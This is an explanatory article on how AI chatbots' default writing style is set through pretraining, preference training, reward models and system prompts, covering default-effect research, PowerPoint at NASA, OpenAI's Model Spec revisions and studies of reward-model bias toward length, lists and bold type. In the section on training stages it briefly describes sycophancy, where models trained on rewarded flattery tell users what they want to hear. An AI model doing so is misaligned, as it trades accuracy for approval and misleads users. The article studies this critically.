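# The default writing style of AI models: how it is chosen, how far it spreads and who answers for it

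## What a default output style is and how it can carry values

A default output style is the formatting, structure, tone and wording that an AI model uses unless instructed otherwise. Someone who asks a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT how to descale a kettle, without saying how to answer, might get a heading, a cheerful first line, five numbered steps and an offer of further help. The company behind the model chose some of these features deliberately, and the rest resulted from the texts and ratings used in training.

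People now do so much writing with a few AI models that one model's habits can appear in the emails, essays and reports of people who have never met. When texts by different people become more similar in style, this is called stylistic convergence. How much of it AI models cause is an empirical question. Whether it is a problem is harder to say, because that depends on whether a style affects only how a text reads or also conveys a view of how people should reason and speak to each other.

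Developers can respond by aiming for a neutral default, a single style meant to favour no group, culture or viewpoint. They can also offer or assign several styles, known as plural defaults, so that no single one becomes the standard. A third option is a user-adaptive default, which the model adjusts to each user based on context, memory or past choices.

### The parts of a style

Formatting is the visible layout of an answer, including its headings, bullet points, bold type and length. Structure is the order of the content and the way its parts connect, such as whether the conclusion comes first or later. Tone is the attitude an answer conveys to the reader, such as warmth, formality or confidence. Wording is the choice of words and phrases. These overlap. Bullet points leave little room for connecting words such as "because" and "unless", so changing the formatting tends to change the structure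 too.

A default style is a tendency rather than a fixed template. The same model may answer a request for a bedtime story in prose and a request to compare phones in a table. The default is the style a user gets without asking for a particular one, but the developer may still have given the model instructions. Many products come with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation and that the user usually cannot see. Two companies that build on the same model can therefore have different defaults.

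### One question, two answers

Suppose an employee has sent a client last year's price list. Nobody has noticed, and she asks a chatbot whether to tell her manager.

One version of the answer has two bold headings, for and against telling the manager. The four bullet points in favour are that honesty builds trust, the manager can correct the prices before the client orders, the error may surface anyway, and owning up looks professional. The four against include embarrassment and the chance that the client never notices. The last line is that the right choice depends on her workplace. The other version has no headings. Its first paragraph is advice to tell the manager today, since the mistake is easy to fix until the client places an order. The second is advice on how to do it: one sentence on what happened, then the corrected list, and no long apology.

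The list suits a reader who wants to weigh the considerations herself and is able to. But it puts four bullets on each side in the same type size, so a moment's embarrassment looks about as important as a client paying the wrong price. That doesn't help her if she came to the chatbot because she couldn't weigh these things. The two paragraphs suit someone who wants a recommendation and will act on it, but they leave out most of the reasons on the other side, and she would have to ask for them.

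The two answers also give the chatbot different kinds of authority. The list serves as a reference and leaves the decision to the employee, although the selection of those eight points still steers her, less visibly. The direct advice reads like that of an experienced colleague, and she may trust it more than she should, given that the chatbot has no information about her manager. The manager's own authority matters too. "Tell her today" presupposes a workplace where a junior person can bring a superior bad news without being punished. The same brisk paragraph is bad advice in an office where such news goes through a senior colleague first, or where people lose their jobs for admitting errors.

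The list fits the view that a good answer covers the relevant points and leaves the reader free to decide, while the paragraphs fit the view that a good answer takes a position. People disagree about which of these an adviser owes them, and their disagreement is about values. A developer who makes one version the default makes that choice for everyone who does not ask for the other.

The example changes several things at once. Both a headed list and two flowing paragraphs can give a firm recommendation or avoid the question, so testing the effect of formatting alone requires keeping the advice the same and changing only the layout.

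### Where a default comes from

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage affects its style. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. After pretraining, the model can imitate a legal brief, a forum quarrel or a recipe, but it has no consistent way of responding to people. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It is still more likely to use some languages and registers than others, because they make up far more of the collection.

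Next the developer trains the model on example answers, which people or other models have written to show what a good reply looks like. The model learns a house style at this stage. If the writers are told to use steps and headings, the model learns to use them too.

The next stage uses preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better. The developer uses these records to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then uses the scores to train the chatbot further. This stage can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose raters choose the headed list over the two paragraphs 55 times in 100. The reward model learns to score lists a little higher, and a chatbot trained hard towards higher scores may end up producing lists nearly every time. The size of the effect depends on the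 mathematics of the reward model and on how strongly the developer trains the chatbot towards higher scores. If raters reward flattery, the same process leads to sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour.

The system prompt comes last, and a developer can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model. One sentence in it about bullet points can change the format of millions of answers.

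"The developer's choice" therefore covers very different things. Someone wrote the system prompt and could explain it, but quite possibly nobody decided that a narrow majority of raters should determine the layout of nearly every answer.

### Why people keep defaults

A user who dislikes the style can ask for another in one sentence, or pick a personality preset, a ready-made tone in the chatbot's settings. Research on defaults in other fields suggests that many people will keep the default. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, give three reasons from earlier work. Keeping the default takes less effort than switching. People read it as a recommendation from whoever set it. They also treat it as something they already have, so any alternative looks partly like a loss.

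Organ donation is the standard example of how defaults affect choices. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. When respondents had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed in, and when they had to choose with nothing pre-selected, 79% said yes. Changing the answer took a mouse click, so effort explains little of the gap. People given no default answered almost the same way as the opt-out group, which means the opt-in default kept people from what they would otherwise have chosen. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that about 15% of people on average counted as consenting in four opt-in countries, compared with about 98% in seven opt-out countries.

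The country comparison now looks somewhat less convincing. In an opt-out country, the consent figure counts everyone who has not objected, including people who have never considered donation, and Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even eminent writers misread it. Consent also doesn't always lead to donation, because relatives can refuse and hospitals need surgeons and coordinators. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised actual donation by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed five countries before and after they switched, which removes fixed differences between countries, and found no increase. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, studied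 countries that switched between 2000 and 2023 and found a 7% rise in deceased donors, which could be due to chance, and a 29% fall in living donors. A review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), is more favorable to presumed consent but treats it as one factor among many.

So the default changed entries in a register much more reliably than it changed the supply of organs. That gap is smaller for writing, because the text is itself the outcome. Someone can paste a chatbot's bullet points straight into a memo, whereas a donation also depends on relatives and surgeons. But the organ-donation record gives reason for caution about whether the default also changes how that person writes unaided.

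Defaults have a large but inconsistent effect across many kinds of decision. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared an opt-in with an opt-out condition. On average the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations, and by about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. Forty-six of the 58 results were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two went the other way. Two coders rated how much each study's design involved effort, an implied recommendation and a reference point. Defaults had a larger effect where they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but the studies hardly varied it, so this result is little evidence about cases where switching takes a lot of effort.

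Defaults are one kind of "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open, and the evidence for nudges in general has been seriously challenged. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for the tendency of positive results to be published more often and got 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, they got 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, which is too wide to show whether these nudges work. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects lie symmetrically around their mean, and that no single average can describe such different interventions. In the experiments of *The Limits of Defaults*,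 defaults had an advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer.

These studies looked at people accepting or declining an option, so applying them to chatbot style is an inference, though it seems a fair one. Many users have no training in layout and may take a tidy, fluent answer as a model of how professionals write, which makes the default an implied recommendation. After some months of such answers, a plain paragraph can look unfinished because the default has become a reference point. People also decide quickly when they are rushing to send a work email. A form at least shows the box they could tick instead, while a chat window shows only one answer in one style.

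### PowerPoint as a precedent

Software has helped to set a professional norm before. *Missing the Point* (Harris, 2004), an article on PowerPoint in the US government, reports that by 2004 about 300 million people were using the Microsoft program to make more than 30 million slide presentations a day. People at many government meetings had come to expect slides. PowerPoint did not require bullet points, but its AutoContent Wizard supplied ready-made headings such as "Goals and Objectives" and showed presenters where to put their bullets. Microsoft developed the wizard in the mid-1990s after users complained of writer's block in front of blank slides.

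In *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (2003), Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the display of information, attacked the "standard default" presentation in a passage that Wordyard's *tufte vs powerpoint* (2003) reproduces. He charged that it cuts evidence and thought short, breaks narrative and data into fragments, and uses one deeply hierarchical structure for every type of content. A bulleted outline easily shows that one point ranks below another, but it is much worse at showing that one point causes another or holds only under some condition.

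Tufte used the example of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return in February 2003 after a piece of foam had struck the wing during launch. While it was still in orbit, the team assessing the damage gave a briefing from PowerPoint slides by Boeing engineers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reprinted one of the slides with Tufte's commentary. The slide spread 11 simple sentences over six levels of hierarchy. The word "conservatism" in its title sounds reassuring, but it described the choice of test models, not the likely damage. The engineers mentioned only at the bottom that the debris was, on one estimate, 640 times larger than the pieces in the data behind their damage model (later analysis put it at 400). The Board found it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide and not realize that lives were in danger. NASA officials also repeatedly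 gave the Board slides in place of technical reports, a practice it called "an illustration of the problematic methods of technical communication at NASA".

Those later slides matter more to the question of norms than the famous one. Bulleted slides had become such an ordinary way to report engineering that officials gave them to the investigators of a fatal accident. One reason, according to a consultant to similar commissions who commented on Tufte's page *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, is that a slide deck counts as a "deliverable" in government, and presenting it can fulfil an obligation.

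How far the software contributed to the accident is open to dispute. The Board traced the accident to NASA's organisation as well as to the foam, and described hurried managers who cut a 40-minute briefing to a three-minute item. Annetta Cheek, who coordinated plain language at the Federal Aviation Administration, told Harris that people who read out their slides would otherwise read out note cards. In *Big Brother speaks*, Tufte answers this kind of objection by comparing slides and technical reports for the same presenters and content. The presenters were NASA engineers and the content was rocket science, and the investigators still preferred technical reports. That preference is the judgement of expert readers, however, and nobody had the engineers write up the foam strike in both formats and then tested the managers.

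Talks built on lists of points are also older than PowerPoint. Tufte notes that speakers had used overhead transparencies for years, so the program may have spread and reinforced a habit that offices already had. And the norm could change. Harris reports that by 2004 NASA sometimes banned PowerPoint briefings and required engineers to write up some technical findings as narrative.

### The scale of use and the chain from developer to norm

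ChatGPT alone now has about four times the audience that PowerPoint had in 2004. OpenAI announced at its developer conference in September that more than 1.2 billion people use it every week, according to the Serbian news report *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts the February figure at 900 million and the current number of paying users at just over 100 million, so roughly eleven in twelve users pay nothing. These are OpenAI's own counts, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. The audience is enormous even if the true number is much lower, and Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, describe help with writing as the most common use of such models.

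The claim that AI defaults shape how people write depends on three steps. A developer's choice changes the model's output, the output changes what users write, and enough changed texts create a shared norm, a way of writing that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Any of these steps could fail, so a large audience is not enough to create a norm.

A model might use headings because they are common on the web, regardless of what its developer wanted. To show that a developer's choice caused a style, researchers need cases where the output changed when the choice did, or experiments that change one step of training and keep the rest the same.

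A model's default style may not carry through to the finished text, because the user may rewrite the draft, ask for another style, or use the model only to look things up. Abdulhai and colleagues had three commercial models revise student essays from 2021, and all three moved the essays in a common direction. This result describes the revisions a user gets back, but how much of them the user keeps has to be measured separately.

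The shared norm is the hardest part to establish. Texts can grow alike for reasons unrelated to AI, and many AI-drafted emails in one style don't by themselves show that a norm exists. Better evidence would be people writing that way without a chatbot, or readers thinking less of those who don't. Slides had become something like a norm in this sense at NASA by 2003. Researchers would still need to show that people had adopted values along with the style, since someone can pick up a taste for lists with headings from a chatbot and remain just as willing to give a worried colleague a straight answer.

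## What developers' published documents say about style

The documents AI companies publish about how they want their models to behave are the most direct evidence of the style they intended. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, covers the models in ChatGPT and those that other businesses build into their products through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. The first version came out in May 2024 and the eighth on 29 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the latest two versions. OpenAI set out its style rules at length in the October 2025 version and deleted most of them a year later.

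### Levels of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each of its instructions one of five levels of authority, which determine which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. From strongest to weakest, the levels are Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Nobody can switch off a Root rule during a conversation. Only OpenAI can change a System rule, for instance to suit a younger user. A business that builds on the model can change Developer rules, and either the business or the user can change User rules.

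A User-level default applies until someone explicitly asks for something else. A Guideline can also be overridden by context, such as the subject, the user's own tone or earlier conversations. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Realistic pirates swear, so the request overrides the guideline against swearing even though the user didn't mention it.

OpenAI's companion article, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), explains why the Spec puts style and truthfulness at different levels. Tone and style are Guidelines so that people can change them without giving explicit instructions. Truthfulness and objectivity are at User level because they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Someone who types in lower case with no punctuation may therefore get a chattier answer, but someone whose questions suggest a strong political view should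 get the same facts as everyone else, unless they ask for one side's case. Personalization in ChatGPT can likewise change only what is at Guideline level.

OpenAI also explained why it has defaults at all. Someone who asks for code may want a lesson or may only want something that runs. A model could in theory settle this from the Spec's general principles, but in October 2025 OpenAI called that impractical and thought it would make the model harder to predict. The company wrote that "we improve predictability and reliability" by writing the answers down as guidelines, which developers can still change. The March article added that some rules make up for models that can't yet work out the right behaviour. For example, an older rule told models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do so in training.

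Better models make rules of that second kind unnecessary. Users still need predictability, though, because they have to guess what sort of answer will come back.

### Tone and formatting in the October 2025 version

Most of the rules on layout and manner were Guidelines. OpenAI asked for lucid, succinct and well-organized writing, without clichés or "purple prose". The model was to use bold type, italics and bullet points "judiciously", to help the reader scan the answer, and to answer questions directly instead of listing facts. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the capital of France. The approved reply names Paris in one sentence, while the rejected one describes France's location, history and cuisine before naming Paris in its last sentence.

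OpenAI wanted the model to sound like a colleague, not a close friend, and to write replies that a user could show to a coworker, teacher or doctor. If a user writes "Hello.", the model should reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and OpenAI marked "Yo! What's up?" as unprofessional. If the user opens with "yooooooooo", the casual reply is correct and the formal one is a mistake. Context overrides a Guideline here, since the user never asked for slang.

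In its rules on length, OpenAI wanted thorough answers and finished products, such as an email the user could send immediately, but no redundant text. Such text wastes the reader's time and the developer's money, since developers generally pay by the amount of text. OpenAI also told models to avoid excessive hedging, such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution."

OpenAI's default for layout was Markdown, a simple notation in which typed symbols produce headings, bold type, lists and tables. The rule allowed these features without requiring any of them, and said to use them "judiciously". A model that used bullets in half its answers and one that used them in a tenth could both meet that standard. OpenAI was stricter about speech. In one example, a user in a voice conversation asks what to consider for a 30th birthday party. The rejected reply is a list of seven headed items, and the approved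 one is a quick overview with an offer of more detail.

Together, these rules favour the two plain paragraphs over the headed list in the earlier example of the employee who sent out an old price list. OpenAI wanted advice to be concrete and practical, with the answer first. A list that ends by saying the right choice depends on her workplace comes close to the hedging OpenAI told models to avoid. But OpenAI also asked for a rationale and relevant alternatives where appropriate, so the ideal reply would have told her to speak to her manager and then mentioned the main reasons against. OpenAI had in effect decided, through rules about clarity and conversation, that an adviser should commit to a recommendation.

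Under the 2025 text, a model could match the way a user wrote, but it was not supposed to guess from context who the user was and write for that sort of person. In one example, a user in traditional dress asks for dinner recipes over video. The model should ask which cuisines the user likes, and choosing recipes to match the culture the clothes suggest is a violation. In another, a user asks the model to continue talking about Mount Everest in a Nepalese accent. The model should change only its accent, so a reply that also adds "my friend" and mentions brave sherpas fails.

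### The revision of 29 October 2026

The August 2026 version of the Spec still had a chapter called "Use appropriate style", with items as different as "Love humanity", "Be warm" and "Use Markdown". The chapter disappeared in October, when OpenAI replaced the Spec's main chapters with five values: being faithful to human intent, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the new introduction states that OpenAI deliberately leaves many details of style, personality and interaction unspecified, and that users' preferences fill them in.

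OpenAI's Model Spec still protects objectivity more strongly than style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want this because it thinks they would like to hear it. The model may therefore infer that a reader prefers short paragraphs, but not that the reader prefers agreement.

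OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the new structure on the general ground that more capable models need to understand what people intend and value, so that they can use judgement where instructions don't cover a case. This fits what the company wrote in March about rules that compensate for weak models. It doesn't answer the other argument for defaults, that they let people know what to expect. For style, OpenAI seems to have decided that fitting the individual is worth some loss of predictability.

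A new section of the Spec covers how the model should learn a user's preferences, including those about style. The model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations, so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and it should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. In OpenAI's example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, because simply placing the order would ignore the earlier request and refusing would give it too much weight. By the same reasoning, the model shouldn't assume that a user who wanted bullet points in a packing list also wants them in a letter of condolence.

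It is also unclear which preferences should count, since people can like an answer at first and later find that it served them badly. In the new text, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that decides privately what a person "really" wants. It asks the model instead to consider how the user might respond with more information or more time to think. This is sensible guidance for a decision such as sending an angry email, but it is harder to apply to layout, because few people reflect on whether headings helped them.

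The new value of acting with care restores some of the old material in another form. Under this value, the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting, and briefly describe the important trade-offs when several approaches are reasonable and the user probably wants to compare them. In the price-list case, the model would have to consider that bad news in the office goes through a senior colleague first. The employee would have to mention this, or the model would have to make an assumption about offices in general.

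When a new user asks a first question, the model has no user preferences to follow, but it still has to answer with or without headings. The revision therefore removed most of the written description of the default style but not the default itself, which is set by training and any system prompt the product uses. In its March article, OpenAI had defended the Spec by arguing that a clear public target lets people tell whether a behaviour "is a bug or a feature". A user who complains about too many bullet points now has much less to cite than in 2025, when there was a rule about judicious formatting.

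### Whether the deleted rules were about style

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. It removes kindness, "love humanity" and "be curious", the last two of which had been whole sections at User level. Mowshowitz would have moved them up the hierarchy instead, and he objects that OpenAI misdescribed part of what it cut: "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire."

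The levels OpenAI assigns to its rules support this. Its March account says tone and style are matters for Guidelines, and the rules on warmth, directness, professionalism and Markdown are Guidelines in the October 2025 text. Curiosity is one level up, along with the sections "Be rationally optimistic" and "Be responsible". A section at that level was supposed to apply until someone explicitly asked otherwise, so loving humanity had the same standing as objectivity. OpenAI kept objectivity as a strong default and placed loving humanity under style.

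OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier release in which the warm and empathetic manner had its own chapter, "Be approachable", while "Use appropriate style" dealt with formatting and delivery. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company expanded its principles for the model's personality and put them in the style chapter. When OpenAI later cleared out that chapter, it contained both statements of character and instructions for typesetting equations.

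The examples in the October 2025 text are more mixed. For "Be curious", a user asks how two apps agree on a secret key when anyone could be listening. The approved reply and the two rejected ones all describe Diffie–Hellman key exchange. OpenAI rejected one for its dry tone and the other for its romantic phrasing about numbers that whirl around. The model therefore had to show curiosity through tone, whatever the section's opening lines meant by it. The rule on warmth similarly treats kindness as a way to make conversations friendlier and less mechanical.

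Other sections changed the substance of an answer. Under "Be rationally optimistic", a user says they are still bad at drawing faces. The rejected reply says they are probably better than they think. The approved one agrees that faces are hard and suggests practising one feature at a time. Under "Be responsible", a user grieving for their father says their friends seem tired of hearing about it. The rejected reply says the friends probably are tired of it, and that the user can dwell on the loss or move on. That would be bad advice even if it were worded more gently. The approved reply suggests a support group, a counsellor or a journal, and offers to listen.

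So Mowshowitz is right that the style chapter contained values, although curiosity is a weaker example than the others. It is less clear whether those values are gone. Under the new Spec, the model should consider everyone its work affects, encourage users' ties with the people around them and not become a substitute for those ties. A model that did all this would treat the grieving user well. But OpenAI dropped the attitude behind the conduct, which may matter in situations the rules don't anticipate.

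Mowshowitz connects this to a difference between companies. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution, and Mowshowitz reads it as emphasizing character and virtue, whereas the Spec consists of principles and rules of action. The October revision, if anything, widened the contrast. A developer that starts from character can't easily leave out style, because being kind or frank is partly a matter of how one talks, while one that starts from rules can delete those about manner and keep the rest. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft became the third of these companies to publish a rulebook for its AI, in September 2026.

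### Changes to the default outside the Spec

OpenAI changes its default style far more often than it changes the Spec. Its release notes list five style changes between January and May 2026. In January it rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, then ChatGPT's quick everyday model, to make the default personality more conversational. In February it made the model's tone more measured and had it put the most important information first. Two updates in March cut caveats, "overly declarative phrasing" and teasers such as "You'll never believe…". The May update to GPT-5.5 Instant made overlong or "bullet-heavy" replies less common.

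OpenAI did not revise the Spec between December 2025 and August 2026, so the same text was compatible with a chattier default in January and a more measured one in February. The text is still relevant, because the May update looks like a correction towards its rule on judicious formatting. The update also suggests that models had been breaking that rule for some time.

OpenAI's first example of the teaser phrasing it wanted less of is "If you want…". Yet in the Spec's drawing example, the approved reply ends by offering some exercises, "if you want to go that route". According to the March article, the sample replies are meant to demonstrate the desired style as well as to illustrate a rule. A polite offer isn't quite a teaser, and the habit may have come from somewhere else in training. But sample replies also show a style, and the new Spec has plenty of them, so it probably still guides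 style to some extent by example.

On 29 October, the day OpenAI retired the style rules, it also changed the style that many of its users get by default. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, records that GPT-6 in ChatGPT became more concise and less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans and for anyone not signed in. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the main GPT-6 model unchanged and got the new version only after using up their message allowance. At least for a while, the default style depended on what a user paid.

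The next models continued in the same direction. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model since November 2026, writes more concisely by default, and advises them to review prompts that contain "be concise" (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*). An instruction written for a wordier model could make Astra's answers too short. Businesses that kept the same system prompts may find that their products' writing style has changed.

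This guidance describes how a particular model writes, whereas the Spec describes how OpenAI would like models to write. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* makes a separate claim, that the new models use fewer output tokens, the small units of text in which developers measure and pay for a model's work. A model can save tokens by reasoning more briefly before it replies, so a lower token count alone is weak evidence about the length of the answers people read.

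Changes made through system prompts, as OpenAI's January change was, are harder for the public to follow. The release note describes the intended effect, smoother and more natural exchanges, in two sentences but doesn't give the wording of the prompt. In the Spec, OpenAI commits to further openness when it adapts a model's behaviour "in significant ways", including through system messages. It has also promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. Neither promise makes clear whether a friendlier tone for hundreds of millions of people counts as significant.

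### Intended and actual behaviour

Documents like these are good evidence of what a company wants, or at least of what it is willing to be held to, but they can't establish what its models do. In every version of the Spec discussed here, OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect it, and the March article gives four reasons. Training can lag behind a revision, since OpenAI usually writes the Spec for the behaviour it expects up to three months ahead. Training can accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec. No training covers every situation. Finally, a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then fail in new situations.

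*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how closely its models follow its Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts, which cover 225 separate points in all the parts of the Spec that concern text. One prompt combines a rule about authority with a rule about format. A business has set up a "HaikuBot" that must always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three to choose from. The model passes only if it writes only one haiku. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads each reply alongside the Spec and a short note on what would count as compliance. It gives the reply five scores from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

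GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, complied on 72% of prompts. GPT-5 Thinking had the best result, 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, reached 87%. Part of the rise reflects changes to the Spec since OpenAI trained the older models. In almost all of the main chapters, which then included style, GPT-5 Thinking did best and GPT-4o worst, by ten points or more. Guo and Wolfe attribute the improvement partly to work on personality. They caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often people ask such things.

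The test can also miss patterns in a model's default style because it passes or fails each reply separately. Bullets might be reasonable in any single answer, so a model could pass on every prompt and still use lists far more often than its readers would like. The results also predate GPT-6 and the October revision, which left the graders with far fewer style rules to apply.

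## Tests of how training and ranking shape style

A chatbot's default style depends on training on people's choices between answers as well as on written rules. Researchers can test the effect of this training directly by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether its score changes, or by changing the preference data and checking what the trained chatbot writes.

### How a taste for lists enters the score

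Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a score. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of d:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. The chance approaches 100% as d grows but never reaches it, which allows for raters who disagree or choose carelessly. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the chance.

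A developer trains the reward model by adjusting its scores until they predict the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula has no separate place for layout, so anything that sways raters ends up in the same number:

score = value of the content + weight × amount of the style feature

Style can be measured with simple counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold type. If raters pick the longer answer more often than the shorter one, the weight on length will tend to be positive, whether or not the extra length helped anyone.

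Suppose, using invented numbers, that answers A and B have equally good content and A's layout gives it an advantage of 0.25. The formula gives A a share of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)) = 0.562, or about 56% of the votes. Someone looking through a hundred of these votes could easily attribute a 56–44 split to chance.

Training can widen that gap further, depending on how heavily the developer penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its earlier behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard solution to the trade-off between score and penalty, in which the chance of each answer grows in proportion to e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If a chatbot used lists and prose equally often before training and lists score 0.25 higher, it ends up using lists 56% of the time with β at 1, which matches the raters' split. It uses them 92% of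 the time with β at 0.1, and more than 99% with β at 0.05. Real training runs may stop well short of this solution.

### Length, lists and bold type in preference data

Early work concentrated on length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained small Llama models on three collections of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and machine-made preferences between assistant replies. Answers grew longer in all three, from an average of 100 tokens to 230 for the general questions. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the improvement in reward remained for the general questions, 27% for the assistant replies and 53% for the technical answers.

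They also trained a chatbot without a reward model, rewarding it only for coming close to a target length. On the general questions, judges preferred its answers to those of the earlier model 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. Results on the other two collections were equally close. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but this can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the earlier model produced longer texts than the length reward did and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from earlier behaviour kept the chatbot from simply repeating itself, so it had to reach its target by describing things more fully.

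Length is therefore partly a real sign of a fuller answer, but it is harder to say the same of bold type. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed a particular format from answers and asked judges to choose between the versions with and without it. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of 200 pairs, with a list in about 76% and with emojis in about 87%. In records of human votes, people also tended to prefer long answers, bold type and lists, though generally less strongly than GPT-4, and they did not share its preference for emojis and links.

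The same researchers measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. They removed all examples with lists from a collection of preference data, trained a reward model on the rest, and found that it scored the list version higher 51% of the time, which is close to neutral. Then they added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. The figure rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. The reward model still favoured bold type 57.5% of the time after training on data without any, so that preference must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the Llama model they had built it on. Chatbots trained with any of these reward models, including the cleaned one, used more bold type and lists than before.

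The later paper *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the reward models' preferences with people's. It examined 2,500 examples from a collection that many leading open reward models use. When only one of the two answers had a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.64 in the formula above. But those answers could differ in other ways, so the researchers also rewrote answers to add one feature at a time and collected new human judgements.

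Reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs on lists, but in more than half on vague answers and on jargon, because the models favoured both much more than people did. Training with a better reward model would reduce jargon but not lists, since the preference for lists matches raters' choices fairly closely.

*compar:IA* (2026), a paper about a French government site where people compare chatbots in French, concedes that stylistic bias is difficult to separate from what users really prefer. A vote doesn't show whether the user went by length, tone or layout without reading both answers, or liked an answer's lists because they made it easier to use.

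The question a developer asks raters also matters. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in a collection where GPT-4 had rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and obedience to instructions separately than in collections that asked for one overall choice. Whoever writes the rating form therefore helps decide how many headings a chatbot will use, probably without realizing it.

### Attempts to remove the preference

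Three years after the early work on length, reward models still often follow style when it conflicts with content. One standard test, RM-Bench, starts from a correct and an incorrect answer. A language model rewrites each one so that it exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). In the hard part of the test, the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran five reward models on it, which scored the right answer higher between 45% and 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

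Liu and colleagues also collected real votes in which people had preferred the answer with the less favoured style. The five reward models matched the human choice in 20% to 51% of these cases. These figures don't measure overall accuracy, because the set includes only cases where style and the human vote conflict, but four of the five models clearly tended to prefer the more favoured style. The researchers then found the patterns inside each reward model that tracked features such as length and confidence, and reduced their influence on the final score. This raised average agreement with the human votes by 18 percentage points, to about 51%.

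Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can leave it preferring short ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 180 words and a correct answer in two versions, of about 170 and 480 words. An older model often picked the long correct answer over the wrong one, but did no better than chance with the short correct answer. Several of the newest models, whose makers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, tended to score the wrong answer above the long correct one.

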